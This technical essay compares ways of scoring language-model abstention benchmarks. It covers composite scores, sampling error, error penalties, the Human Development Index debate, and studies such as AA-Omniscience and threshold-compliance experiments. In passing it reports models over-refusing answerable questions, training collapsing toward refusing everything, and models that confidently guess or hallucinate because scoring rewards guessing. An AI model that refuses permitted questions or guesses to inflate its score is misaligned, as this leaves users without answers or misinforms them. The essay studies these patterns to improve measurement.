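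During such a collapse, the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress. But the answer score falls towards zero, and so do the product and the minimum, so a composite can expose the failure even where it would make a poor reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent the collapse by lowering the reward for refusing whenever the model refuses too often. Che and colleagues instead train the model to answer every question and state its confidence. They let it abstain only after training, when its confidence is below a chosen threshold.

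## What do these scores cost in precision and clarity?

A benchmark score is an estimate, because a different set of similar items would have given a different score. Suppose that, across all possible items, a model would answer 70% of the answerable ones correctly and abstain on 70% of the unanswerable ones. If a tester gives it 100 of each, each component has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 0.046. This is the typical distance between the observed score and the true one.

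When the tester averages the two components, their errors partly cancel out, and the standard error falls to 0.032. For a product based on *n* answerable and *m* unanswerable items, it is approximately

√(*b*²·*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *a*²·*b*(1 − *b*)/*m*)

which gives 0.045 here. The product therefore looks less precise, but it also rises more when a model improves. If both components go from 0.7 to 0.8, the average rises by 0.10 and the product by 0.15, from 0.49 to 0.64. The last column of the table shows how often a comparison between two such models would be significant at the 5% level.

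| Rule | True score | Average observed score | Standard error | Chance of detecting a rise to 0.8 on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.032 | 64% |
| Product | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.045 | 65% |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.674 | 0.038 | 54% |

The product detects equal gains in answer accuracy and abstention as well as the average does, though both scores miss this ten-point improvement about a third of the time. Taking the square root of the product brings the standard error back to 0.032.

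When the two true scores are equal, the observed minimum is too low on average, because it takes whichever score had the less favorable sampling error. The shortfall is the standard error of one component divided by √π, or about 0.026 when both true scores are 0.7 and each component has 100 items. With 25 items each, the observed minimum averages about 0.65, and with 400 it averages 0.687.

This bias affects balanced models much more than unbalanced ones, so it can reverse a ranking. A model with true scores of 0.95 and 0.69 has an average observed minimum of 0.69, because its first score is almost never observed to be the lower one. It would usually rank above the model with 0.70 on both, even though its true minimum is lower.

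Testers can calculate an interval for any composite by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of the same size from the test items, at random and with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. For the minimum, however, resampling adds more random variation, so the bootstrap repeats the downward bias. A safer method is to calculate a one-sided 95% lower limit for each component and report the lower of the two. With 70 successes out of 100 on each component, that limit is 0.62.

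All these figures assume independent items. If several questions share a passage, the tester should resample whole passages, or whole pairs if the items are matched.

### Passing every part

Examiners face the same problem when candidates must pass every part of an exam, since bad luck on one part is enough to fail. Suppose a benchmark requires 0.60 on both components and a model's true scores are 0.65 on both. With 100 items for each component, the model has a 12% chance of scoring below 0.60 on each one and a 23% chance of doing so on at least one. If only the average had to reach 0.60, the model would fail 6% of the time.

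In return, the stricter rule prevents more wrongful passes. A model with true scores of 0.65 and 0.55 should fail, but it passes 16% of the time if it has to pass both parts and slightly more than half the time if only its average counts.

A rule that requires a pass on every part can become severe when there are many parts. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* reports an examination of 13 trainee surgeons across eight stations. Nine passed on their total score, including all seven senior trainees, but only one passed every station. A rule requiring eight passes would therefore have failed at least six of the seven seniors, though some of those failures might have reflected real gaps in skill. The same nine trainees passed under a milder rule that required the overall pass mark and a pass on at least half the stations.

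Schools that select children for gifted programmes often require a nomination before a test. This rule also requires every part to go well, since a child whom nobody nominates cannot make up for it on the test. McBee, Peters and Miller, in *The Impact of the Nomination Stage on Gifted Program Identification*, found that under common conditions such systems can easily miss more than 60% of gifted students. That figure depends on how well nominations work, so it doesn't apply to benchmarks, but the mechanism does.

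McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014) compared three ways of combining school assessments in *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*: requiring students to pass all of them, requiring them to pass any one, and averaging the scores. They examined how the choice affects the number of students selected, the range of their abilities and the quality of the measurement, and noted that very little research had done so before. With the same pass marks, requiring students to pass every assessment never selects more of them than requiring them to pass any one.

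According to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*, averaging tends to be more reliable than requiring a pass on every part, though many healthcare educators strongly prefer the second. The consequences of wrong decisions also matter. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* points out that a medical student who is wrongly failed loses time and has to do extra work, while one who is wrongly passed may endanger patients. A tester deciding whether a model can give medical advice might reasonably accept more wrongful failures than one ranking models for general use.

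More items reduce both kinds of error. With 400 items per side instead of 100, the model with true scores of 0.65 would wrongly fail about 3% of the time instead of 23%.

### When ten items decide the score

Many benchmarks have far fewer unanswerable questions than answerable ones. Suppose a test has 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions, and a model's true scores are *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3.

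| Rule | Score | Standard error | Share of the variance from the 10 unanswerable items |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions pooled | 0.84 | 0.032 | 21% |
| Average of *a* and *b* | 0.60 | 0.074 | 95% |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.131 | 99% |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.145 | 100% |

One more right abstention raises this model's product by 0.09, while one more right answer raises it by 0.003. The 90 answerable questions therefore contribute almost nothing to the product's uncertainty, and adding more would hardly reduce it. Splitting the same 100 questions evenly would reduce the standard error from 0.131 to 0.060. The best split for this model, 18 answerable and 82 unanswerable questions, would reduce it to 0.050. A model with the opposite imbalance between its scores would need the reverse split, so an even split is a sensible compromise for a leaderboard.

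The number of unanswerable items also limits how precisely a tester can estimate *b*. If *b* is around 0.7, the tester needs about 80 items to estimate it to within ten percentage points and about 320 to within five.

*MARO*, the study of Korean policy reports, uses 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions. It compares a system of five language-model agents with a baseline that retrieves passages and calls a model once. Each system answered all the questions three times.

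In the first run, the baseline refused all ten unanswerable questions, and the five-agent system refused none of them outright. Even these extreme refusal rates have wide 95% intervals, from 0.72 to 1.00 for the baseline and from 0 to 0.28 for the five-agent system. All three runs use the same ten questions, so they don't amount to 30 unanswerable items. Repeating the questions reduces the effect of chance variation in a model's replies, but not the effect of which questions the designers chose to write.

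*MARO* grades correctness from 0 to 2, and including ten unanswerable questions in a plain average changed its main comparison. On the answerable questions alone, the five-agent system led the baseline by 0.141 (interval 0.015 to 0.274). Over all 100 questions, its lead was 0.060 (interval −0.080 to 0.200) and no longer statistically significant.

A product magnifies such effects. One variant of the five-agent system replaces its answer with a refusal when a check finds too little support for the answer. In three runs on the same questions with the same software, it cleanly refused seven, five and six of the ten unanswerable questions. Its answer score *a*, taken here as the mean correctness mark on answerable questions divided by 2, stayed between 0.67 and 0.71. But the product of *a* and the clean refusal rate was 0.47, 0.34 and 0.43.

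### What counts as abstaining

The five-agent system mostly hedged on unanswerable questions, noting the missing evidence but giving a nearby figure anyway. Whether a hedge counts as an abstention decides whether its product is respectable or zero:

| Run | Five-agent system, hedges count | Five-agent system, hedges do not count | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.66 |
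| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |

These products are calculated from the published marks and counts. In the first run, the five-agent system ranks first if hedges count as abstentions and scores zero if they don't. In the other two runs, the baseline ranks first either way, because the five-agent system hedged less often and answered outright more often. *AgentAbstain* had a similar problem with agents that stopped without explaining why, but its rankings changed less because it had far more items.

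The baseline has a perfect abstention score, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions in each run. In about half of those cases, it had retrieved at least one passage containing relevant evidence. These refusals and wrong answers both lower *a*, so a reader can't use the product to distinguish them.

Grading errors also make the scores less precise. In *MARO*, a language model judging whether replies were proper refusals matched human reviewers in only 45 of 80 cases, while a keyword rule matched them in 67. The rule counts a reply as a clean refusal only if it contains the phrase "cannot be confirmed" and is shorter than 400 characters. At the keyword rule's rate of disagreement, one or two labels in every ten would differ from a human's, and each of those shifts *b* by 0.1.

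This is easy to fix because the subset is small, and people can label ten or even a hundred replies by hand. Testers can also report refusals, hedges and answers separately, as *MARO* does, and calculate the composite both ways. If the ranking changes, readers need to know which behavior they prefer before they can use the ranking.

### Zeros in the wrong place

A product gives zero to a model that never abstains, which is usually the intention, but it can also give zero to a model that was unlucky. A model with a true abstention score of 0.1 has a 35% chance of failing all the unanswerable items in a test with ten of them, and a 0.5% chance in a test with 50. The interval for *b* matters most when the observed value is zero, because without it readers may conclude that the model can't abstain at all.

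A poorly chosen formula can even give zero to a perfect model. Hongshen Xu and colleagues proposed the Reliability Score in 2024 to balance helpfulness and truthfulness:

RS = α·T + (1 − α)·C

Here α is the share of questions the model attempts, T is the share it does not answer wrongly, and C is the share it answers correctly. The more questions the model attempts, the more weight the score gives to avoiding errors and the less it gives to accuracy.

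*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) tries the formula on a set with only unanswerable questions. A model that abstains on all of them has α = 0 and C = 0, so it scores 0. A model that abstains on half and invents answers to the rest has α = 0.5 and T = 0.5, so it scores 0.25 and ranks above the first model, even though it is worse.

The fault can occur on other sets too. Because T equals 1 − α + C, the formula simplifies to C + α(1 − α). The second term is largest when a model attempts half the questions. A model that attempts fewer than half can therefore raise its score by replacing an abstention with a wrong answer.

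Suppose 30 of 100 questions are answerable. A perfect model answers those 30 correctly, abstains on the other 70, and gets a Reliability Score of 0.51. If it gave false answers to 20 of those 70 instead of abstaining, its Reliability Score would rise to 0.55, but the product of *a* and *b* would fall from 1 to 0.71.

An and Xu propose a replacement, the harmonic mean of one F1 score for answering and another for abstaining. On the set with only unanswerable questions, this formula gives 0/0 for the perfect abstainer and 0 for the half-guesser, because neither model can answer anything correctly. An and Xu report 1 and 0.67, respectively, but those are the values of the abstention F1 alone.

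The product of *a* and *b* is also undefined on such a set, because *a* would be a share of zero items. Designers should calculate a composite only when both subsets contain items, and otherwise report the one component they can measure. This matters when a leaderboard breaks results down by subject, because a small category may have no answerable or no unanswerable questions.

### Harder items and new rankings

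With a minimum, the relative difficulty of the answerable and unanswerable questions determines which component counts. If the answerable questions are so hard that every model's accuracy on them is below its abstention score, the minimum ranks models by accuracy alone.

Suppose model X has an answer score of 0.60 and abstains on 30 of 60 unanswerable items, while model Y has an answer score of 0.45 and abstains on 42. The designer then adds 40 more unanswerable items. The table compares the results if both models fail all the new items with the results if both pass them all. Each cell gives X's score first and the winner in brackets.

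| Unanswerable items | *b* | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 60 | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.550, 0.575 (Y) | 0.300, 0.315 (Y) | 0.50, 0.45 (X) |
| 40 added, both fail | 0.30, 0.42 | 0.450, 0.435 (X) | 0.180, 0.189 (Y) | 0.30, 0.42 (Y) |
| 40 added, both pass | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.650, 0.635 (X) | 0.420, 0.369 (X) | 0.60, 0.45 (X) |

Both models fail the new items, so these items show no difference between them, but they can still change which model wins. Adding them multiplies each abstention score by 0.6, and therefore each product too, so the products keep their order. The winner by minimum changes because X's minimum, its abstention score, falls from 0.50 to 0.30, while Y's falls only from 0.45 (its answer score) to 0.42 (its new abstention score). The winner by average changes because the gap in *b* shrinks.

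Adding items that both models pass can still change the product's ranking, because it raises their abstention scores as well as shrinking the gap between them. In the last row, this reverses the order of the products. The ranking is guaranteed to hold only when every model's score is multiplied by the same factor, and in practice new items rarely affect every model equally.

Chance correction solves part of this problem. If a designer adds answerable items that no model can get right, *a* falls, but so does *A*, the score a model would get by attempting everything, so the ratio *a*/*A* in the chance-corrected sum stays the same. No similar correction exists for *b*, so designers still need to fix the set of unanswerable items in advance and avoid comparing composites from different versions of a test.

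### Hidden exchange rates

Any composite score implies an exchange rate, which is how much of one component makes up for a small loss in another. With a weighted average of *a* and *b*, the weights show the rate. With a product, the rate depends on the model's scores, so readers have to calculate it.

Economists argued about such rates when the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) changed its Human Development Index from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean in 2010. The index ranks countries by life expectancy, education and income, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

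Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, explain the change on UNDP's behalf. Under the old formula, improving health had the same priority however bad a country's health was. They argue that people need a basic level of each component to benefit from the others, since schooling is of little use to someone who is starving. They also chose the geometric mean because multiplying one component by a constant leaves the index's rankings unchanged. They acknowledge that the index falls to zero if any component reaches its minimum, so the choice of minimum values matters more than before.

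Martin Ravallion, then head of the World Bank's research department, objected to the tradeoff between income and life expectancy that the Human Development Index's new formula implied. He calculated how much extra annual income per person would make up for losing one year of life expectancy. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, he warned that most users would probably not realise how far the formula had reduced the weight on long life in poor countries.

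Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, put the index's implied value of an extra year of life at $0.51 for Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, and about $9,000 for the richest countries. A policy that raised annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened lives by a year would therefore have raised Zimbabwe's score. The value of a year of life was more than 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times higher.

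The formula explains the low figure. If *Y* is annual income per person and *L* is life expectancy, the value of a year under the 2010 index is

*Y* · ln(*Y*/163) / (*L* − 20)

where $163 and 20 years are the minimums at which the components equal zero. With a life expectancy of 60, a year is worth $1,029 in a country with an income of $10,000, but only $1.02 in a country with an income of $200. The second country's income component is so close to zero that a few extra cents raise it by a large percentage, and a geometric mean rewards percentage gains.

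Under an arithmetic mean with the same limits, a year would be worth about 10% of income in every country, or $1,028 and $21 in these two examples. A year in the richest country would be worth 460 times as much as in the poorest, the same as the ratio of their incomes. The switch to a geometric mean multiplied that ratio by about 37.

In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez replied for UNDP that the index measures people's capabilities, or opportunities to lead a worthwhile life, and does not put a price on life. Extra income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries, so its contribution looks huge in poor ones. He also defended the principle behind the change, arguing that a country in a health crisis, such as an HIV epidemic, should give health more priority than before. Sub-Saharan Africa's average was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula, compared with 64.1%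 under the old one.

The formula supports Rodríguez's point about a health crisis, because the value of another year of life rises by a third if life expectancy falls from 60 to 50. But a very low income reduces that value far more, so the poorest countries benefit little from this. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, agreed that the old formula should not have used a constant rate of substitution between components. He argued that an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty would have fixed this with less objectionable exchange rates.

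*The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, published later in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, concluded that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible exchange rates but that the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. Designers who check only whether a ranking looks plausible could therefore miss an exchange rate that few people would accept.

Multiplying benchmark scores produces equally strange trade-offs when one score is near zero. In the test with Arctic questions, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol had an answer score of 0.58 and an abstention score of 0.02. If its abstention score rose to 0.03, its answer score could fall to 0.39 without lowering the product. On 194 questions, that would mean about two more correct abstentions and 37 fewer correct answers.

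UNDP still uses a geometric mean for its Human Development Index, and its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the minimums, the formula and a worked example for Benin. From these, a reader can calculate that a year of life in Benin counts as much in the index as about $340 of income, or 9% of the average income there. Benin's score is 0.515 and the arithmetic mean of its components is 0.525, so a reader who saw only these two numbers would think the choice of formula hardly mattered.

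Readers can do the same for a benchmark if its designers publish *a* and *b*. Designers can also state how many points of accuracy would change the score as much as one point of abstention, given each model's current scores. For example, the figure is 1.7 for the unbalanced model and 29 for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol.

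## When is an error penalty or a full profile the better choice?

Designers can fix the exchange rate in advance with an error penalty. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*L*, where the designer chooses *L*. Every answer to an unanswerable item is wrong, so a model loses *L* whenever it answers one.

If a model has a probability *q* of being right, answering has an expected score of *q* − *L*(1 − *q*). This is higher than the abstention score of zero when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The threshold is 50% with *L* = 1 and 75% with *L* = 3. A model that is 60% sure of its answer should therefore answer when *L* = 1, because its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but abstain when *L* = 3, because its expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

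Kalai and colleagues describe the same rule as a reward for abstaining. Adding *L* to every mark and dividing by 1 + *L* gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *L*/(1 + *L*) for an abstention, which is 0.75 when *L* = 3.

### What a penalty rewards

Unlike the product, a penalty sets the same threshold for every model. It also covers both reasons to abstain. In the earlier example of a question about a paragraph, an answer had a 48% chance of being right, so with *L* = 1 any model with those estimates should abstain.

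Under an error penalty, admitting ignorance on an answerable question instead of answering it wrongly also raises the score. The model from the first section gave 70 right answers and 40 wrong ones on 150 items, and 20 of the wrong answers were to answerable questions. With *L* = 1 it scores (70 − 40)/150 = 0.20. If it had declined those 20 questions, its score would be 0.33, while its product would still be 0.42.

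The next table applies three penalties to the policies compared earlier, on 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable items:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | *L* = 0.6 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 80 | 120 | 0.04 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 40 | 60 | 0.02 | −0.10 | −0.70 |
| Unbalanced model | 60 | 80 | 0.06 | −0.10 | −0.90 |

A model that always abstains scores zero at any penalty, and zero is the best score in the last two columns. Another model scores above zero only if the share of its attempts that are correct exceeds the threshold. The unbalanced model is correct on 43% of its attempts, so its score falls below zero once *L* passes 0.75. It ranks first only if *L* is between 0.5 and 0.75.

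This has a practical meaning here, although it may look like the flaw that composites were meant to remove. Someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would be better off not using this model. But the result depends heavily on *L*, which somebody has to choose.

A penalty is also compensatory. Suppose a model answers everything on a benchmark with 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable items, and gets 81 right. Its product score is zero because it never abstains. Its penalized score is 0.62 with *L* = 1 and still 0.24 with *L* = 3, because its 81 right answers outweigh the penalty for its 19 errors.

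### AA-Omniscience

The net score that Artificial Analysis reports for AA-Omniscience is a penalty score with *L* = 1, multiplied by 100. For the original version, a program wrote 6,000 short factual questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A language model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Partly correct answers count the same as abstentions.

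At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 at its high setting was more accurate, at 39% against 36%, but its hallucination rate of 81% implies it got about 49% of all questions wrong, for a score of about −10. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Artificial Analysis acknowledged this limitation but noted that no tested model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

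The penalty and the hallucination rate can give different impressions of the same model. MiniCPM5-2B, the small model that later attempted only 29% of the questions, had a hallucination rate that looked respectable, but its net score would be about −13 because most of its attempts were wrong.

Models have improved a great deal since the launch. On version 1.1, from October 2026, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 67, on a scale where always abstaining scores zero. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Publishing some of the questions does not seem to have distorted the results. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

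The leader's score still depends on *L*. Fable 5.2 gave 79% right answers and about 12% wrong ones, so it would score 43 with *L* = 3 and −29 with *L* = 9. Its score would fall below zero once *L* passed about 6.6. The model might well have answered fewer questions if the prompt had included such a high penalty.

### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. A model that knows the rule can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large.

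They tested the idea in February 2026 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, using the consistency check from the first section. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below shows the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | *L* = 0, rule not stated | *L* = 1, rule not stated | *L* = 0, rule stated | *L* = 1, rule stated |
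|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

On plain accuracy with no stated rule, the check lowers every model's score. In the other three columns it raises every score.

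At *L* = 1, the penalty alone makes the check worthwhile, because the second column shows a gain even though the models were not told about the penalty. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 10 percentage points of right answers and 19 of wrong ones, so it raises the score whenever *L* is above about 0.5. For the other three models, the threshold is even lower.

Stating the rule also improved the models' own decisions. Without the check, GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. The gains at *L* = 0 are harder to interpret because the experimenters changed the method there. Abstention was ruled out, so when the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of declining.

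A second comparison avoids this problem. In the run described in the first section, with no mention of scoring in the prompt, GPT-5-mini left most questions unanswered and had a lower accuracy than o4-mini. When told that only correct answers count, it left 1.5% unanswered and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so GPT-5-mini's low accuracy in the earlier run was due to its caution.

The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, all of them scored below zero at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, so they would have done better to decline every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that unstated rules have an advantage, because people rarely give a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

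### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be reacting to the mention of abstention rather than to the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these effects. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. Each version received 500 factual questions with the threshold stated as 50%, 75% or 90%. In half the conditions, the prompt also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

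At a threshold of 75%, adding that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold.

With the extra line, the abstention rate may have stayed nearly constant because the models already abstained on 93% of questions at the 50% threshold, which left little room for an increase. But four other models that abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions raised their rates by at most 3.4 points.

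Checking individual decisions is a stricter test. A model with fixed beliefs should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the 12 versions did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst did it on 40%.

Moon then told the models how likely an answer was to be right, so that they did not have to judge this themselves. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means applying the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. Two 14-billion-parameter models scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention on ordinary questions rose by only about three points when the threshold went from 50% to 90%.

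Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%, but the training did not carry over reliably to other thresholds. The model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at an untrained threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93%.

This is consistent with the results from Kalai and colleagues, whose larger models abstained more at higher thresholds, but it makes a high abstention rate poor evidence that a model adjusted its answering to the stated penalty. A tester who states a penalty should ask the same questions at several thresholds and check that the model answers fewer as the threshold rises.

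Developers can also apply the threshold outside the model. In Moon's version, the model answers every question and separately estimates whether its answer is true. A program converts this estimate into a probability, using a conversion fitted on questions with known answers, and releases only answers whose probability is above the threshold. The share of questions answered then fell as it should when the threshold rose, from 46% to 17% to 4%. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of questions and used it on a harder set, the 75% threshold let through so many errors that declining every question would have scored higher.

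### Scoring at many penalties

No single penalty suits both a person who wants ideas and a person who wants a drug dose. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) therefore proposes publishing scores across a range of penalties. Any rule that gives a fixed mark for each outcome (right, wrong or abstained) reduces to a single threshold, provided that a right answer earns the most and a wrong answer earns no more than an abstention. A sweep over thresholds therefore covers every such rule.

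Ravikumar applied penalties of 1 and 2 to the 2024 SimpleQA results for eight models. The scores below for *L* = 0.5 use the same counts.

| Model | Accuracy | *L* = 0.5 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 18.7 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 7.8 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 10.9 | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | −4.0 | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | −4.7 | −14.5 | −34.1 |
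| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o ranks second on accuracy but sixth with *L* = 1. With *L* = 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first of the eight models, although it got only 23% of its attempts right, compared with 47% for o1-preview. When every model scores below zero, a high rank mostly reflects how rarely a model answered. Including an always-abstain row, as Ravikumar does, shows readers that none of these models is worth consulting at that penalty.

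Trying several error penalties can also check a result obtained with another score. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) adjusted how models that answer questions about images choose their words, so that an instruction to abstain kept its effect. Their main score credits right answers and justified abstentions equally. A model that always abstained would score 32% on their 512 photo questions from blind people, because 166 of the questions are unanswerable. They therefore also scored abstention as zero and tried error penalties of 1, 10 and 100. Their methods beat the standard method for all nine models at every penalty. The result at a penalty of 1 is the most informative, because at a penalty of 100 almost any increase in abstention looks like an improvement.

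### Accuracy–coverage curves

Rescoring the same replies with different penalties shows how the score changes, but not how the model would behave if it were more cautious. To learn that, a tester needs the model's confidence in each answer. The tester keeps only the answers above a confidence cut-off and records the share of questions still answered (the coverage) and the share of those answers that are right (the accuracy). Repeating this for every cut-off gives an accuracy–coverage curve, or a risk–coverage curve if the tester plots the error rate instead of accuracy.

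Suppose a model has answered 100 questions, and the tester tries three cut-offs:

| Answers kept | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Points, *L* = 0 | Points, *L* = 1 | Points, *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| 70 | 60 | 10 | 86% | 60 | 50 | −30 |
| 100 | 72 | 28 | 72% | 72 | 44 | −180 |

The model should answer every question when there is no penalty, 70 questions when *L* = 1, and 40 when *L* = 9. Testing it at only one cut-off would make it look unsuitable for some users whom it could serve well at another.

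In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system with an adjustable cut-off for abstaining on questions that come with a retrieved passage. The model answers once from memory and once from the passage, and two small predictors estimate how likely each answer is to be right. The system abstains if both estimates fall below the cut-off. Varying the cut-off produced a curve that was better than every method that prompted the model to abstain. The predictors were trained on questions with known answers, so a new subject may need new training data.

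A curve describes the options a product offers only if its users can move the cut-off. Users of an ordinary chatbot get one level of caution, so how often the model is right, wrong or abstains at that level matters more to them than the curve.

### Measuring judgment separately

The Refusal Index of Pan and colleagues reduces this kind of information to one number, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong.

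Testers can't observe those chances directly, so they run the questions twice, first allowing refusal and then forbidding it. They then sort the questions into four groups by whether the model refused and whether its answer was wrong. The calculation assumes that each outcome depends on a hidden quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, and finds the correlation between the two quantities that best fits the four counts. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions when allowed to, and gets 50 wrong when it must answer them all. If 40 of the refused questions are among those it gets wrong, the index is about 0.80. If 25 are, as expected by chance, the index is zero.

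The index correlated well (0.85) with a measure that takes much more computation because it needs 100 replies per question. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index between 16 models, so the index also measures something that accuracy does not. Claude models did better on the index than their accuracy predicted, and Gemini and GPT-4.1 models did worse.

Pan and colleagues also included an error penalty, equivalent to *L* = 0.25, in the four-prompt test described earlier. The penalty score's standard deviation across the prompts was 47% of its mean, more than twice the F-score's figure and about five times the Refusal Index's. This comparison is a little misleading, because the penalty score's mean can be close to zero, which inflates the percentage, and because the score ought to change when a model makes fewer errors.

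Like the chance-corrected sum, the index does not account for how much a model knows. A tester also cannot estimate the index for a model that never refuses. It is more useful as one part of a profile than as the basis of a ranking.

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, looks at the probabilities behind a multiple-choice answer. The test adds "I don't know" to the options, and the Distributional Correctness Score is

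(*c* − *w*)(1 − *k*)

where *c* is the probability that the model gives to the correct option, *w* the total for the wrong options and *k* the probability for "I don't know". Suppose two models both give 40% to the correct option. One gives 59% to wrong options and 1% to "I don't know", so it scores −0.19. The other gives 21% and 39%, so it scores 0.12. Accuracy would treat them as equals, because both rate the correct option highest.

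Designers can weight *c* and *w* differently. Weighting *w* three times as heavily as *c* gives the same 75% threshold as an error penalty of 3. Burns tested six small models on 12 benchmarks with equal weights. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which its accuracy was 68%.

The score does not reward a model for reporting its actual confidence. A model that is 60% sure of an answer maximizes its expected score by assigning that answer 100%, and a model that is less than 50% sure should assign 100% to "I don't know". Burns accepts this because the score is meant to reward abstaining over confident error, not to elicit accurate probabilities. But training a model on the score would encourage the overconfidence it is supposed to expose. The score also requires access to the model's internal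 probabilities and a fixed list of options.

### Will readers rank the models anyway?

The strongest reason to publish a profile without a total is that very different models can have the same total. With *L* = 1, a model with 20 right answers, 10 wrong and 70 abstentions scores 10 points out of 100, and so does a model with 50 right, 40 wrong and 10 abstentions.

Ravikumar replies that "practitioners rank". If the publisher does not supply a total score, readers will sort by whichever column they notice first, usually accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, reports each model's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, but its main measure is accuracy. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that separate hallucination tests have little influence while the main rankings reward guessing.

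Even readers who want a profile tend to keep the overall score. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, compares models' strengths using a breakdown of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but still copies the overall score.

Individual components can also mislead, as when tiny models had low hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. Kalai and colleagues point out a similar weakness in calibration error, which is zero for a model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time.

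One compromise is to rank the models and publish the error penalty at which each pair would swap places. This is the difference in their right answers divided by the difference in their wrong ones. On SimpleQA, o1-preview had 13.8 percentage points more right answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.0 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.15 times the credit for a right one. For o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, in the 2026 run with no stated rule, the figure is only 0.08. Readers can therefore see that GPT-5-mini is the safer choice for looking up facts without settling on an exact penalty.

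### Choosing a score

The product suits a benchmark where each ability is of little use without the other. For an agent that can delete files, for example, completing many tasks does not make up for never stopping when an instruction is incomplete. If the designer can build matched pairs, paired accuracy is even better because it also controls for item content.

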